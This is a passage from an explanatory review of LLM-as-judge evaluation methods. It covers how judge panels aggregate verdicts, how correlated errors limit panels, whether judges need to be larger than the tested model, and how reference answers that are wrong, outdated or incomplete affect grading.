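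Leaving unresolved items out of the score, as Inspect does with unreadable verdicts, probably removes the answers that are hardest to grade. Chetlapalli and colleagues count an undecided forecast as a miss, because otherwise a group of models could raise its score by declining the hard questions. That is fair when the voters are the models being tested, but with a panel of judges it would penalise the tested model for its graders' disagreement. It seems better to report the number of unresolved items, along with the pass rates if all of them passed and if all of them failed.

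### Median against mean in DLawBench

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models conduct a legal consultation. The tested model interviews a simulated client and writes a memo, and judges decide which requirements on a list it met, such as asking for a particular document. On most measures, a judge's score is the share of requirements it marks as met. The judges are GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none of them grades a model from its own company. The final score is the median of the judges' scores when three grade a consultation and the mean when two do.

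The researchers prefer the median because it follows the majority. If the judges score 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1, while the mean is 0.67, a score that no judge gave. With two judges there is no majority, so the researchers average the two scores.

They also calculated how using the mean would have changed 168,383 scores from three judges. About half of the scores would have changed by more than 0.05 on each of the two measures that depend most on professional judgment: whether the model asked the right questions and whether the memo dealt with the right legal issues. The headline score for legal reasoning would have changed by 0.038 on average. These are changes to single consultations, and some of them would cancel out in a model's overall average.

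The comparison shows that the rule matters, but not that the median is more accurate. GPT-5.5, which came first, was scored by the mean of two judges and Kimi K2.6 by the median of three, so part of any difference between them could come from the scoring.

The median of the judges' shares can also differ from the result of a majority vote on each requirement. Suppose there are three judges and three requirements, and each judge credits a different requirement. Every judge's score is 1/3, so the median is 1/3, but no requirement has the support of two judges, so a majority vote would give 0. An evaluator who has the verdicts on each requirement can take a majority vote on each one and then calculate the share.

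### Calling a third judge only when two disagree

In *DAFE*, Badshah and Sajjad (2025) propose a method that takes fewer model calls than always using three judges, and they later renamed it CLEV. Two judges mark each answer true or false against a reference. If they agree, their verdict stands. Otherwise, a third judge marks the answer without seeing the other verdicts, and the majority wins. The first two judges were Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, and the third was GPT-3.5 Turbo.

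With two labels, calling a third judge only when the first two disagree always gives the same result as asking all three, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. The only advantage over an ordinary panel of three is therefore fewer calls. The first two judges disagreed on up to 20.3% of answers on TriviaQA and up to 44.3% on FreshQA, a set of questions that includes recent events. Even at the higher rate, the method needs an average of only 2.44 calls per answer instead of 3.

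Badshah and Sajjad report large gains from arbitration. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, it raised macro F1 against human labels from 72.9% to 86.6% and Cohen's kappa from 0.467 to 0.773. The gain over a good single judge is smaller. In the study's main comparison on AmbigQA, which covers answers from four models, single judges had kappas between 0.78 and 0.95, and the three-judge method between 0.91 and 0.97. The three-judge method beat the best single judge for each model by 0.01 to 0.06. This is still useful, especially since an evaluator may not know in advance which judge is best.

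The method doesn't carry over directly to a four-point scale. If the first two judges give 3 and 1 and the third gives 2, no score has a majority, so the evaluator needs another rule, such as taking the median. Arbitration also doesn't help when the first two judges make the same mistake, because they agree and the third judge is never called.

### How the tie rule changed a result

A tie rule distorts a comparison only slightly if both sides tie equally often. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when one side ties more often than the other. In the study, judges chose the better of two answers, one of which was known to be correct. Each decision combined four votes, from two differently worded prompts that were each run with the answers in both orders. A judge could also reply "tie" or give an invalid reply.

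The researchers wanted to know whether lowering the temperature from 1 to 0, which makes a judge more consistent, also makes it more accurate. For the judge Qwen3.6-27B, they applied three rules to the same stored votes on 40 items:

| Rule | Change in accuracy at temperature 0 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| An answer wins only if it has more votes than any other outcome, including "tie" and invalid replies | −1.88 |
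| The same, but a coin toss settles a 2–2 split between the answers | +7.97 |
| Count only votes for one of the answers, and leave equal counts as ties | −4.69 |

The 95% intervals for the first two figures include zero, so the data don't show whether the lower temperature helps. But the difference of 9.84 points between these two rules is statistically significant, with an interval from 1.68 to 18.01. The number of ties explains its size. The share of decisions that were 2–2 splits was 19.06% at temperature 1 and 38.75% at temperature 0. Under the first rule, none of these count as correct. A coin toss gets half of them right on average, so it adds half of the 19.69-point increase in ties.

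A more consistent judge can tie more often if it consistently prefers whichever answer is shown first. Across five sets of votes collected at temperature 0, Qwen split its four votes 2–2 in 929 cases, and in 905 of them it chose the first answer shown all four times. Each answer came first in two of the four votes, so this always produced a tie. Most of these ties therefore reflected a preference for position and were not evidence that the two answers were equally good. Another judge, Gemma 4 31B, had far fewer ties at either temperature, and the choice between the first two rules changed its result by only 0.47 points.

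Accuracy alone also doesn't show the trade-off between wrong decisions and undecided items. Under the first rule, the lower temperature reduced Qwen's wrong decisions by 12.81 points and increased the share of undecided items by 14.69 points. If a wrong decision has a penalty of 1 and an undecided item has a penalty of c, the average penalty per item changes by −0.128 + 0.147c, so it falls as long as c is below about 0.87. On these estimates, the lower temperature is worthwhile unless leaving an item undecided is nearly as bad as getting it wrong.

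### Why nine judges may be worth two

Adding judges reduces ties and evens out individual quirks. A large panel would also be far more accurate than any of its members if judges erred independently, but in practice most of them are often wrong about the same item.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven companies. The main test was natural language inference, in which a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. For each judge, Kohli recorded a 1 for every item it got wrong and a 0 for every item it got right, then calculated how strongly these records correlated between each pair of judges. The number of effective votes is

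n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

where k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, φ̄ is 0 and nine judges count as nine. If the judges always err together, φ̄ is 1 and they count as one. The measured average was 0.391, so the nine judges had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. In other words, the average of their errors varied about as much as the average for two independent judges would.

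| Number of judges | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes at φ̄ = 0.391 | 1.00 | 1.68 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.56 |

The sixth to ninth judges together add less than a quarter of a vote, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 2.56 votes. Choosing judges from different companies helped only slightly, since the average correlation was 0.39 between companies and 0.44 within them. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

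The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with about 94% in a simulation where judges with the same error patterns voted independently. Its most accurate member was right on 71.8%. On two other sets of inference questions, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating their reliability from their votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulation.

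A panel can still be useful. On the main test, it scored 4.5 points above its nine judges' average of 67.5%. The best judge also differed between tests, and Kohli could identify it only by using the human labels. An evaluator without such labels may reasonably prefer a panel to guessing which judge is best.

Unanimity was weaker evidence than it seems because the judges tended to err on the same items. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. They all gave the same label on 319 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. But 36 of the 51 items came from the third of the test on which people disagreed most, so some of the apparent errors may be defensible minority readings. The judges also had no reference answer, and a good one should prevent many shared mistakes when judges grade factual answers.

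Ties, by contrast, were rare. The panel tied on 11 of the 1,000 items in the main test, with votes of 3–3–3 or 4–4–1, and on 4 of 1,000 in another three-label test. Kohli broke the ties with a fixed calculation based on the item number and the votes, an arbitrary but reproducible method. But 11 ties are 1.1% of the items, enough to reverse the panel's 0.2-point lead over its best member.

The human labels also tied for first place on 28 items across the three inference tests, for example with 49 votes each. In the published dataset, these ties were broken by the order in which a Python program happened to store the labels, a rule that nobody had chosen or documented. Switching all 28 to the other label changed the panel's accuracy by at most 0.7 points, but in a test with more ties, a noticeable part of the answer key could be set by accident.

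### Shared mistakes between different kinds of judge

If judges from different companies make similar mistakes, a judge that works differently might be a better addition to a panel. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two "decision models" with three ordinary LLM judges on material that people had already graded, such as essays and dialogues. The decision models return a probability for each permitted grade and write no explanation.

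One decision model, Jev, gave 84 high-confidence grades that differed from the human label. Three LLM judges graded the same items, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong grade. If the errors had been independent, about 50.3% would have done so. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, 86.5% of the verdicts repeated the wrong grade, compared with the 47.9% expected from independent errors.

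Taking the median of the three LLM judges would not have fixed this. The median can differ from Jev's grade only if at least two of the three judges differ from it. Only ten verdicts did so in total, so at most five of the 84 medians could have differed, and at least 79 must have repeated the error. By the same reasoning, at least 67 of 84 medians must have repeated the Decider's error. None of the median panels tested in the study was clearly more accurate than its best member.

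As in Kohli's study, some of these mistakes are open to dispute. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items graded by several people, 62 were on items where the graders had disagreed. The judges may also have lacked conventions that the human graders knew.

Rao and Callison-Burch also tried having a decision model grade everything and pass its less confident verdicts to an LLM judge. This often saved money, but with the cheaper LLM judges it beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when they chose the confidence threshold in hindsight. Another judge adds accuracy only if it is right where the existing ones are wrong, so evaluators should test a candidate on the items their current judges get wrong, as well as checking its overall accuracy.

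## Does the judge have to be larger, or know the answer itself?

Evaluators usually choose a judge that is larger than the model under test, or at least as capable. A larger model tends to follow instructions better, so it is more likely to apply the grading scheme and return a readable verdict. It can also answer more questions correctly itself, so it should be less likely to accept a confident wrong answer.

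The judge's own knowledge matters less if it has a reference answer, because comparing an answer with a reference is much easier than deciding without one whether the answer is true. A small model may be able to make the comparison but still fail when it has no reference.

### Grading questions the judge cannot answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured the two tasks separately. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions about business and finance, with worked reference answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions. Each of the 1,200 responses received three human labels, and a response with any mistake counted as wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses whose labels showed no clear consensus.

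Five of the six models then served as judges. (The sixth, Gemma 2 2B, could not produce verdicts in the required format consistently enough.) Because the judges had also taken the test, the researchers knew which questions each judge could answer itself. The table shows Cohen's kappa with the human labels for three of the judges when they graded one response at a time:

| Judge | Did it answer the question correctly? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
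|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | no | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | no | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

The judges did little better than chance without a reference on questions they had got wrong themselves. Writing their own reference first helped little or not at all, because that reference was wrong. When GPT-4o had to choose the correct one of two responses, using its own wrong answer as the reference seems to have made its judgments worse. Kappa was 0.30 with no reference, 0.16 with its own and 0.83 with a human-written one.

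It is safer to compare figures along a row than between rows, because the rows cover different questions and kappa depends on how many responses are correct. GPT-4o's kappa is higher on questions it could not answer (0.81) than on the others (0.59), but this doesn't mean that not knowing the answer makes it a better judge.

Qwen 2.5 7B with human-written references (0.54 and 0.56) agreed with the human labels more than GPT-4o did with its own references (0.52 and 0.13). These figures cover different questions, because each judge's groups depend on what it could answer, but Krumdick and colleagues report that the small judge can also do better when both grade the same responses. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) had earlier found that models with a reference could judge accurately even when they had answered the question wrongly.

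The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa across the five judges was 0.69 with human-written references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers and 0.46 with no reference. Checking an answer is usually quicker than writing one, and each finance question took about an hour to write, clean and verify. But skipping the check is risky. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers that come with MT-Bench, and 15 of the 40 that the researchers reviewed were wrong or had invalid reasoning.

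These judges date from 2024, and current ones could answer many more of the questions. But the models being tested have also improved, so evaluators now write harder questions, which the judge may again be unable to answer.

### Questions that no model could answer from memory

Some questions are too hard for any judge to grade without a reference answer. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, an experimental type. Many ask for a figure that no single paper contains, such as the median efficiency of a whole class of devices. A program computed the correct answers from 45,441 device records. Six systems, all built on the model Qwen3-14B, gave 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct.

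Three judges graded every answer with the reference, with the material the system had retrieved, and with neither. Their kappas with the computed verdicts were:

| Judge | Reference | Retrieved material | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.982 | 0.576 | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.673 | 0.226 | 0.087 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.621 | 0.248 | 0.112 |

The two small judges, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, did better with a reference than Claude Opus 5.5 did without one. But when all three had the reference, Claude Opus 5.5 was much better than the other two. It passed 0.1% of wrong answers, while Qwen3-14B passed 10.3% and Qwen3-8B passed 17.0%. Comparing an answer with the reference took some work, because the judge had to find the claim in a few sentences of prose, match lists of papers exactly and apply a numerical tolerance that varied with the type of question.

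Size may not explain the whole gap. The researchers ran the Qwen judges in a compressed form that fits on one consumer graphics card, and Qwen3-14B was grading its own answers.

The retrieved material hardly helped Claude, because eight passages cannot confirm a median drawn from hundreds of papers. Source material is more useful when it settles the question. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge graded 500 question-answer pairs. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of correct answers it passes and the share of wrong answers it fails) was 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer. The paper notes that part of the reference answer's advantage is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats it.

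The same paper concludes that a reference makes grading worse when it is only one of many acceptable outputs. In its test on 310 summaries, a judge given a reference summary flagged more error-free sentences as wrong than a judge without one. This evidence is weak, because the increase was statistically significant under only one of the two ways of scoring the judge's output. The conclusion is still plausible, and it is one reason to reserve reference-based grading for questions with a settled answer.

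### Generous verdicts without a reference

Several studies found that a judge that doesn't know the answer errs mostly by passing answers it should fail. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, ran two sets of experiments covering three languages. The first, which they call calibration, tested what the judges knew about the task they were grading. The second tested how much their verdicts changed depending on whether the prompt included a reference answer and where it appeared.

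Without a reference, the judges tended to credit wrong answers. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes were generally for the better when checked against a sample of human labels. The 85% is a maximum, so it doesn't show how generous a typical judge is. The study recommends comparing a judge's verdicts with and without references on a sample before relying on it to grade without references.

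*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judge models rate single responses to 5,000 prompts. The ratings varied between runs and clustered near the top of the scale. The paper's explanation is that most responses look good when the judge has nothing to compare them with.

The solar-cell study allows a more exact measurement because the true accuracy, 20.4%, is known. Without a reference, Qwen3-8B estimated the accuracy at 62.1% and Qwen3-14B at 48.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 estimated it at 23.0%, close to the true figure, but passed 11.1% of the wrong answers and failed 30.7% of the correct ones. These errors almost cancelled out in the overall accuracy because wrong answers were about four times as common as correct ones.

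Over-crediting also varied between the systems under test, which distorted their ranking. One of the six answered from memory, without searching any papers, and had the lowest share of correct answers, at 4.2%. Both Qwen judges ranked it first when they had no reference. Claude did not, but it passed 46.6% of the wrong answers from a system that queried the database of devices, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that searched text. Showing Claude the queries and their results reduced that share to 26.0%, and giving it the reference reduced it to 0.8%. Han and colleagues suggest that mistakes in a database calculation are hard to spot in the fluent summary written from it.

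### How small can a judge with a reference be?

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 judges with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model; "14B" in a model's name means 14 billion of them). The judges graded two models' answers to eight sets of questions in maths, science and general reasoning, and always had a reference answer. Each judge made 64,824 judgments per configuration, and a program determined the correct verdicts.

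The best judge, Phi-4, has 14 billion parameters and was right 89.55% of the time. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion, reached 88.22%, and Qwen3-4B reached 87.81%. Below that size, accuracy fell more quickly. Qwen3-1.7B reached 85.96%, but Qwen3-0.6B reached only 76.37% and the smallest Llama model 65.53%, each in its better configuration. Every judge with three billion parameters or more gave a readable verdict over 98% of the time, so following the required format was not the main difficulty.

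The paper concludes that reliable evaluation "does not require large proprietary models". That goes beyond the experiment, which included no judge above 14 billion parameters on these questions. The experiment shows that a 4B judge can come close to a 14B one, but the solar-cell results show both can be far behind the best.

About 60% to 65% of the top three judges' errors were lenient, meaning that they passed a wrong answer. If most answers in the test were correct, that figure understates how often wrong answers passed. For example, suppose a judge errs on 10 of 100 answers, 6 of those errors are lenient, and 25 of the 100 answers are wrong. The judge then passes 6 of the 25 wrong answers (24%) and fails 4 of the 75 correct ones (5%).

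Some of the lenient errors may come from the program that determined the correct verdicts rather than from the judges. Accuracy was lowest on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a short passage. Laddha and colleagues attribute this to the common sense the test demands. But the judges were given the correct answer, and when they reasoned first, six judges between 4B and 14B all scored between 79.2% and 79.8%. The program could have caused this uniform limit, because it counts a response as wrong whenever it can't extract a final answer. A judge that rightly passed such a response would appear to have made a lenient error.

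Size also mattered little in other comparisons once a judge was competent and had a reference. In *Judge's Verdict*, 54 models graded 1,994 answers that three people had also graded. Kappa between pairs of people averaged 0.801. Gemma 3 27B reached 0.812 with the human graders, and Llama 3.1 405B, which is fifteen times larger, reached 0.790. When a judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another, this kind of test can hardly show whether a larger judge would be better.

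*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 on several tasks. On 200 answers from the *Judge's Verdict* data, the 1.7B model matched the human grade 59.5% of the time and the 32B model 53.0%. With so few answers, the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that size helped. On LLMBar, a deliberately difficult test in which the judge picks the better of two responses, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 67.8%, mostly between 1.7B and 4B.

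### Does it help if the judge reasons first?

Instead of using a larger model, one can have the judge reason before giving its verdict, which can take much less computation. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran three small Qwen3 models with and without their reasoning mode on RewardBench, where a judge chooses the better of two responses. For the 4B model, reasoning raised accuracy by 10.5 percentage points on average and took 1.82 times the computation. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt instead raised accuracy by 4.5 points and took 8.16 times the computation.

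The reasoning mode helped most on RewardBench's reasoning questions, where it raised the 4B model's accuracy from 77.1% to 96.1%. With the reasoning mode off, giving the model a reference written by a stronger model raised its accuracy to 85.7%. The smallest model stayed below 50% on two of the four categories even with reasoning.

Reasoning before the verdict has mixed effects when the judge only has to check an answer against a reference. *SLMJURY* compared verdicts of at most ten tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) with verdicts after up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. Of the 13 judges that could do both, eight were more accurate on maths when they answered immediately, and eight were more accurate on general questions when they reasoned first. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to, while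 Qwen2.5-3B's fell from 96.0% to 85.5% on one of the maths sets.

According to the paper, that drop happens because the judge follows the tested model's working, finds the steps plausible and accepts the wrong result. A judge that only compares two numbers can't be misled this way. However, the prompt for short verdicts also included an instruction to look only at the final answer, which may account for some of the difference.

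Letting a judge reason therefore makes sense when it has to work something out, such as whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, or what the correct answer is when there is no reference. For short numerical answers, a quick comparison may work just as well, and an evaluator can test both methods on a small sample.

### When the tested model is better than the judge

A new model may be able to answer questions that no available judge can. If the judge relies on its own knowledge, it may then penalise the new model for being right. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model X gets the same 80 right and 10 more, and model Y gets the same 80 right and 15 more. If the judge marks both against its own answers, it also credits them for every mistake they share with it:

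| | Truly correct | Shares the judge's mistake | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Model Y | 95 | 5 | 85 |

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the better model always gets the lower score when there are two possible answers and the tested models get right every question the judge does. The effect should be weaker with free-form answers, because two models can be wrong in different ways, but it doesn't disappear when there are more than two options. When the researchers used Llama 3 70B's answers to mark ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the ranking changed considerably, even though Llama's own accuracy was 79%.

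A correct reference answer largely removes the need for the judge to be as good as the model it grades. In *SLMJURY*, for example, the 3.8B Phi-4-mini graded two models' answers to a set of school maths problems with 98.2% accuracy. One was a 32B model that solved 95.5% of the problems, and the other solved 82.5%. Passing every answer would have given only about 89% accuracy.

For such a model, the evaluator's money is usually better spent on references than on a larger judge. The references can come from experts, from a calculation on measured data or from a model whose answers people have checked. Evaluators can also write questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify, such as a number that satisfies a set of equations. A larger judge is still worth paying for when it is difficult to compare an answer with the reference, as it was with the solar-cell answers, but it may still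 not follow a reference that conflicts with its own answer.

If nobody can supply reference answers for the whole test, an evaluator can have people label a random sample and use it to correct the judge's average. Dorner and colleagues show that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, even the best correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed. If 1,000 labelled answers would measure the model's accuracy precisely enough without a judge, the evaluator still needs at least 500 with one, however many other answers the judge grades.

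## What happens when the reference answer is wrong, incomplete or disputed by the judge?

A reference answer helps only if it is right and the judge follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges follow it by deliberately replacing correct references with false ones. They took questions from four datasets, gave each question a second, false reference, and had GPT-4o write a full-sentence answer to match each of the two. One question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is Shere Khan, and the false one is Bing Russell, a name drawn from another question. The judge's instructions define a correct answer as one that agrees with the reference, so all four combinations have a known verdict:

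| Reference | Candidate answer | Verdict the judge should return |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Mowgli's main enemy is Shere Khan | correct |
| Shere Khan | Mowgli's main enemy is Bing Russell | incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Mowgli's main enemy is Shere Khan | incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Mowgli's main enemy is Bing Russell | correct |

The task requires little more than comparing two names. Most of the 13 judges were right over 95% of the time with the original references, but many did far worse with the false ones. The table shows results for SciQ, a set of science questions, with false references drawn at random from other answers of the same type (a person for a person, a number for a number). The last two columns split the accuracy with false references into the two cases.

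| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, false reference | Fails the original answer, as it should | Passes the matching false answer, as it should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 85.5% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 42.1% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 23.1% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 83.9% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 74.6% | 94.4% |
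| Qwen3 4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 91.2% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 24.0% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 91.8% | 98.8% |

(The published figures for the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B are slightly inconsistent, since its two cases average 84.5%.)

A judge that ignored the false references and graded from memory would get both cases wrong and score 0%. A judge that failed every answer would score 50%, and GPT-4o comes close to doing this. It usually fails "Shere Khan" because that answer doesn't match the reference, but it also fails "Bing Russell", presumably because that answer is false. Qwen2.5 72B behaves more like a judge grading from memory, since it passes the original answer 77% of the time even though the reference contradicts that answer.

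### Evidence that the judge's own beliefs are the cause

Lee and colleagues attribute these failures to what the judges learned in training, and several of their results support this explanation. Random false references lowered accuracy more than plausible ones, which GPT-5 wrote to resemble human mistakes. On SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 77.1% with plausible references and to about 50% with random ones. Real errors in a dataset are more likely to be plausible, so the table above is close to a worst case.

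Famous names in false references also harmed grading more than obscure ones. A judge was less likely to accept Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man* than an obscure person. Judges followed false references more readily on questions about fast-changing facts, where their own knowledge is probably weaker, than on questions about facts that never change.

The researchers also read 50 explanations by GPT-4o, all from cases where its verdict was right at first but became wrong when the prompt asked it to reason first. In every one, the judge overruled the reference. In the Mowgli case, it wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan. The explanations show how the failure happens but not how often, because the researchers chose only cases that had gone wrong.

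In another test, Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge had answered differently from the original reference, and replaced the reference with the judge's answer. Accuracy was nearly the same with either reference. They take this as evidence that judges can follow the instructions when the reference agrees with their beliefs. But the original references contradicted the judges' answers, so judges that always relied on their own answers should have been less accurate with those references. A likely explanation is that a judge has little confidence in its wrong answers and accepts the correct one when it sees it. This would fit Krumdick and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o made good use of human-written references on questions it had answered incorrectly.

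### What helps a judge follow the reference

Using a larger judge model did not reduce the loss of accuracy from false references. On NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, random false references lowered accuracy by 23.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B, 30.4 points for the 32B model and 24.2 points for the 72B model.

Reasoning models did much better overall. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B lost 13.8 points on SciQ, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. The small Qwen3 4B was an exception, as its reasoning version was only slightly more accurate on SciQ than its ordinary version. The ordinary version usually rejected the false answer that matched the reference. The reasoning version accepted that answer but also wrongly accepted the original answer, which the reference contradicted.

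Changing the prompt helped little. Lee and colleagues tested this only on GPT-4o, whose accuracy on SciQ had fallen by 48.7 points with random false references. Telling it to grade only by the reference and ignore outside knowledge reduced the fall to 34.1 points. Adding worked examples with false references barely changed the fall, at 49.2 points, and asking for an explanation before the verdict increased it to 66.2. With plausible false references, asking for an explanation reduced the fall slightly, from 22.0 to 17.8 points.

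GPT-4o dates from 2024, and GPT-5's results suggest that the problem is largely gone in stronger reasoning models. But evaluators still use small non-reasoning models as judges because they are cheap, and a strongly worded instruction is not enough to fix the problem in them.

### When should the judge follow the reference?

Sometimes the evaluator wants the judge to follow a reference that contradicts the judge's training data. *Cortex* (2026), for example, studies how to write new information into a model's parameters, and tests whether the edited model gives the intended answer. Its grading prompt tells the judge to decide "according to the gold target". An edit may replace a fact the judge learned in training, so a judge that relied on its training could mark a successful edit as a failure. The same applies to questions about a fictional world or a company's internal rules.

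An ordinary test of factual knowledge uses the reference to check whether an answer is true, so a judge that overrules a bad reference may give a better verdict. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", which apparently meant who played the girl in the 2003 film. The tested model explained that it was taking the question to be about the characters, and answered that. The judge ignored the reference and passed the answer, which broke the grading rule. The researchers still found the answer hard to fault, because the question was so unclear.

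If a judge overrules a reference without flagging it, the evaluator can't tell whether the verdict is based on the reference or on the judge's own answer. A sensible compromise is to have the judge grade by the reference and separately flag any reference that appears wrong, so that a person can check it.

Such a check is necessary because models often agree on a wrong answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audited multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity where at least half of the models had chosen the same non-reference answer. A model with access to authoritative sources found the reference correct in 65.4% of these cases and mislabelled in 23.8%. In the rest, either the verdict was uncertain or both answers were wrong. Replacing the reference with the models' most common answer would therefore have introduced nearly three errors for every one it fixed.

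### Outdated and mistaken references

Reference answers can become wrong when facts change. A dataset from 2023 gives China as the most populous country, but the answer is now India. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, selected questions whose answers change over time from five popular datasets and compared the references with current answers from the web. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of these references no longer matched.

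The highest figure, for BoolQ, is hard to believe, because its questions are yes/no and even references chosen by coin toss would match the current answer about half the time. The retrieval system was right in about 90% of the cases that people checked, so some of the mismatches are probably its mistakes. The figures for the other four datasets, 24% to 37%, are more plausible but also subject to retrieval errors. On 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the model and dataset, the tested models gave an answer that matched the retrieved one but not the reference.

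A judge that follows a wrong reference will fail correct answers. Lee and colleagues found that judges are most likely to defer to the reference on fast-changing facts, where the reference is also most likely to be out of date.

Some references are wrong or too narrow from the start. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) revised OpenAI's SimpleQA, a widely used set of short factual questions. Removing duplicates and balancing the topics left 1,218 questions. They dropped 101 of these as ambiguous or because reliable sources disagreed, and another 44 because sources gave numbers more than 5% away from the reference. They corrected other references where they could.

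They also gave numerical references an acceptable range. The old prompt required a match to the last significant figure, so a judge rejected 2,111,532 as the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 because the reference was 2,111,578. The new range for that question runs from about 2.01 to 2.22 million. Small counts still have to match exactly, while medium-sized quantities usually get a margin of 1% and very large ones 5%. Setting the range for each question also avoids a general tolerance, which might let "1900" pass for "1896". On the same 1,073 questions, the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4, although the model hadn't changed.

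Checking every reference takes a lot of work, so evaluators often start with questions that strong models got wrong. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, did this for 15 sets of questions. For about half of the items it removed, at least two of its three judges gave an incorrect reference as the reason. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, focused on one system's confident answers that had scored zero. About 95 disputed references remain unchanged because the researchers could not prove them wrong.

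Rechecking only failed answers finds errors efficiently but tends to raise scores. It can reveal a wrong reference that made a correct answer fail, but not one that made a wrong answer pass. It also can't give the overall error rate, as *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* acknowledges. That would require checking a random sample.

Mistakes in the labels also make good judges look worse than they are. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) combined a judge with programmed rules and agreed with the labels 93% of the time in four tests of answer checking. The researchers examined 80 of the remaining disagreements and attributed 27 to their system and 53 to labelling errors or ambiguity. An example of ambiguity is whether 1 + 3.14 is equivalent to 1 + π, which depends on whether the question requires an exact answer. The researchers were classifying their own system's disagreements, so the split may favour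 it, but it suggests that a judge's last few percentage points of measured error can be due to the labels as much as to the judge.

### Correct answers that the reference leaves out

A reference may be true but omit other correct answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) measured how often this happens in the pilot study of *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*. People judged 115 of 141 answers correct and 26 wrong. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the wrong ones. Accepting any answer that contained a reference reduced the false rejections to 19 but let two wrong answers through.

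In an audit of 60 answers, exact match had rejected ten correct answers that meant the same as a reference. A judge could have accepted them. But 11 of the 52 reference lists were partly wrong. For example, one question asked for both the source and the end of a river, and the reference gave only the end.

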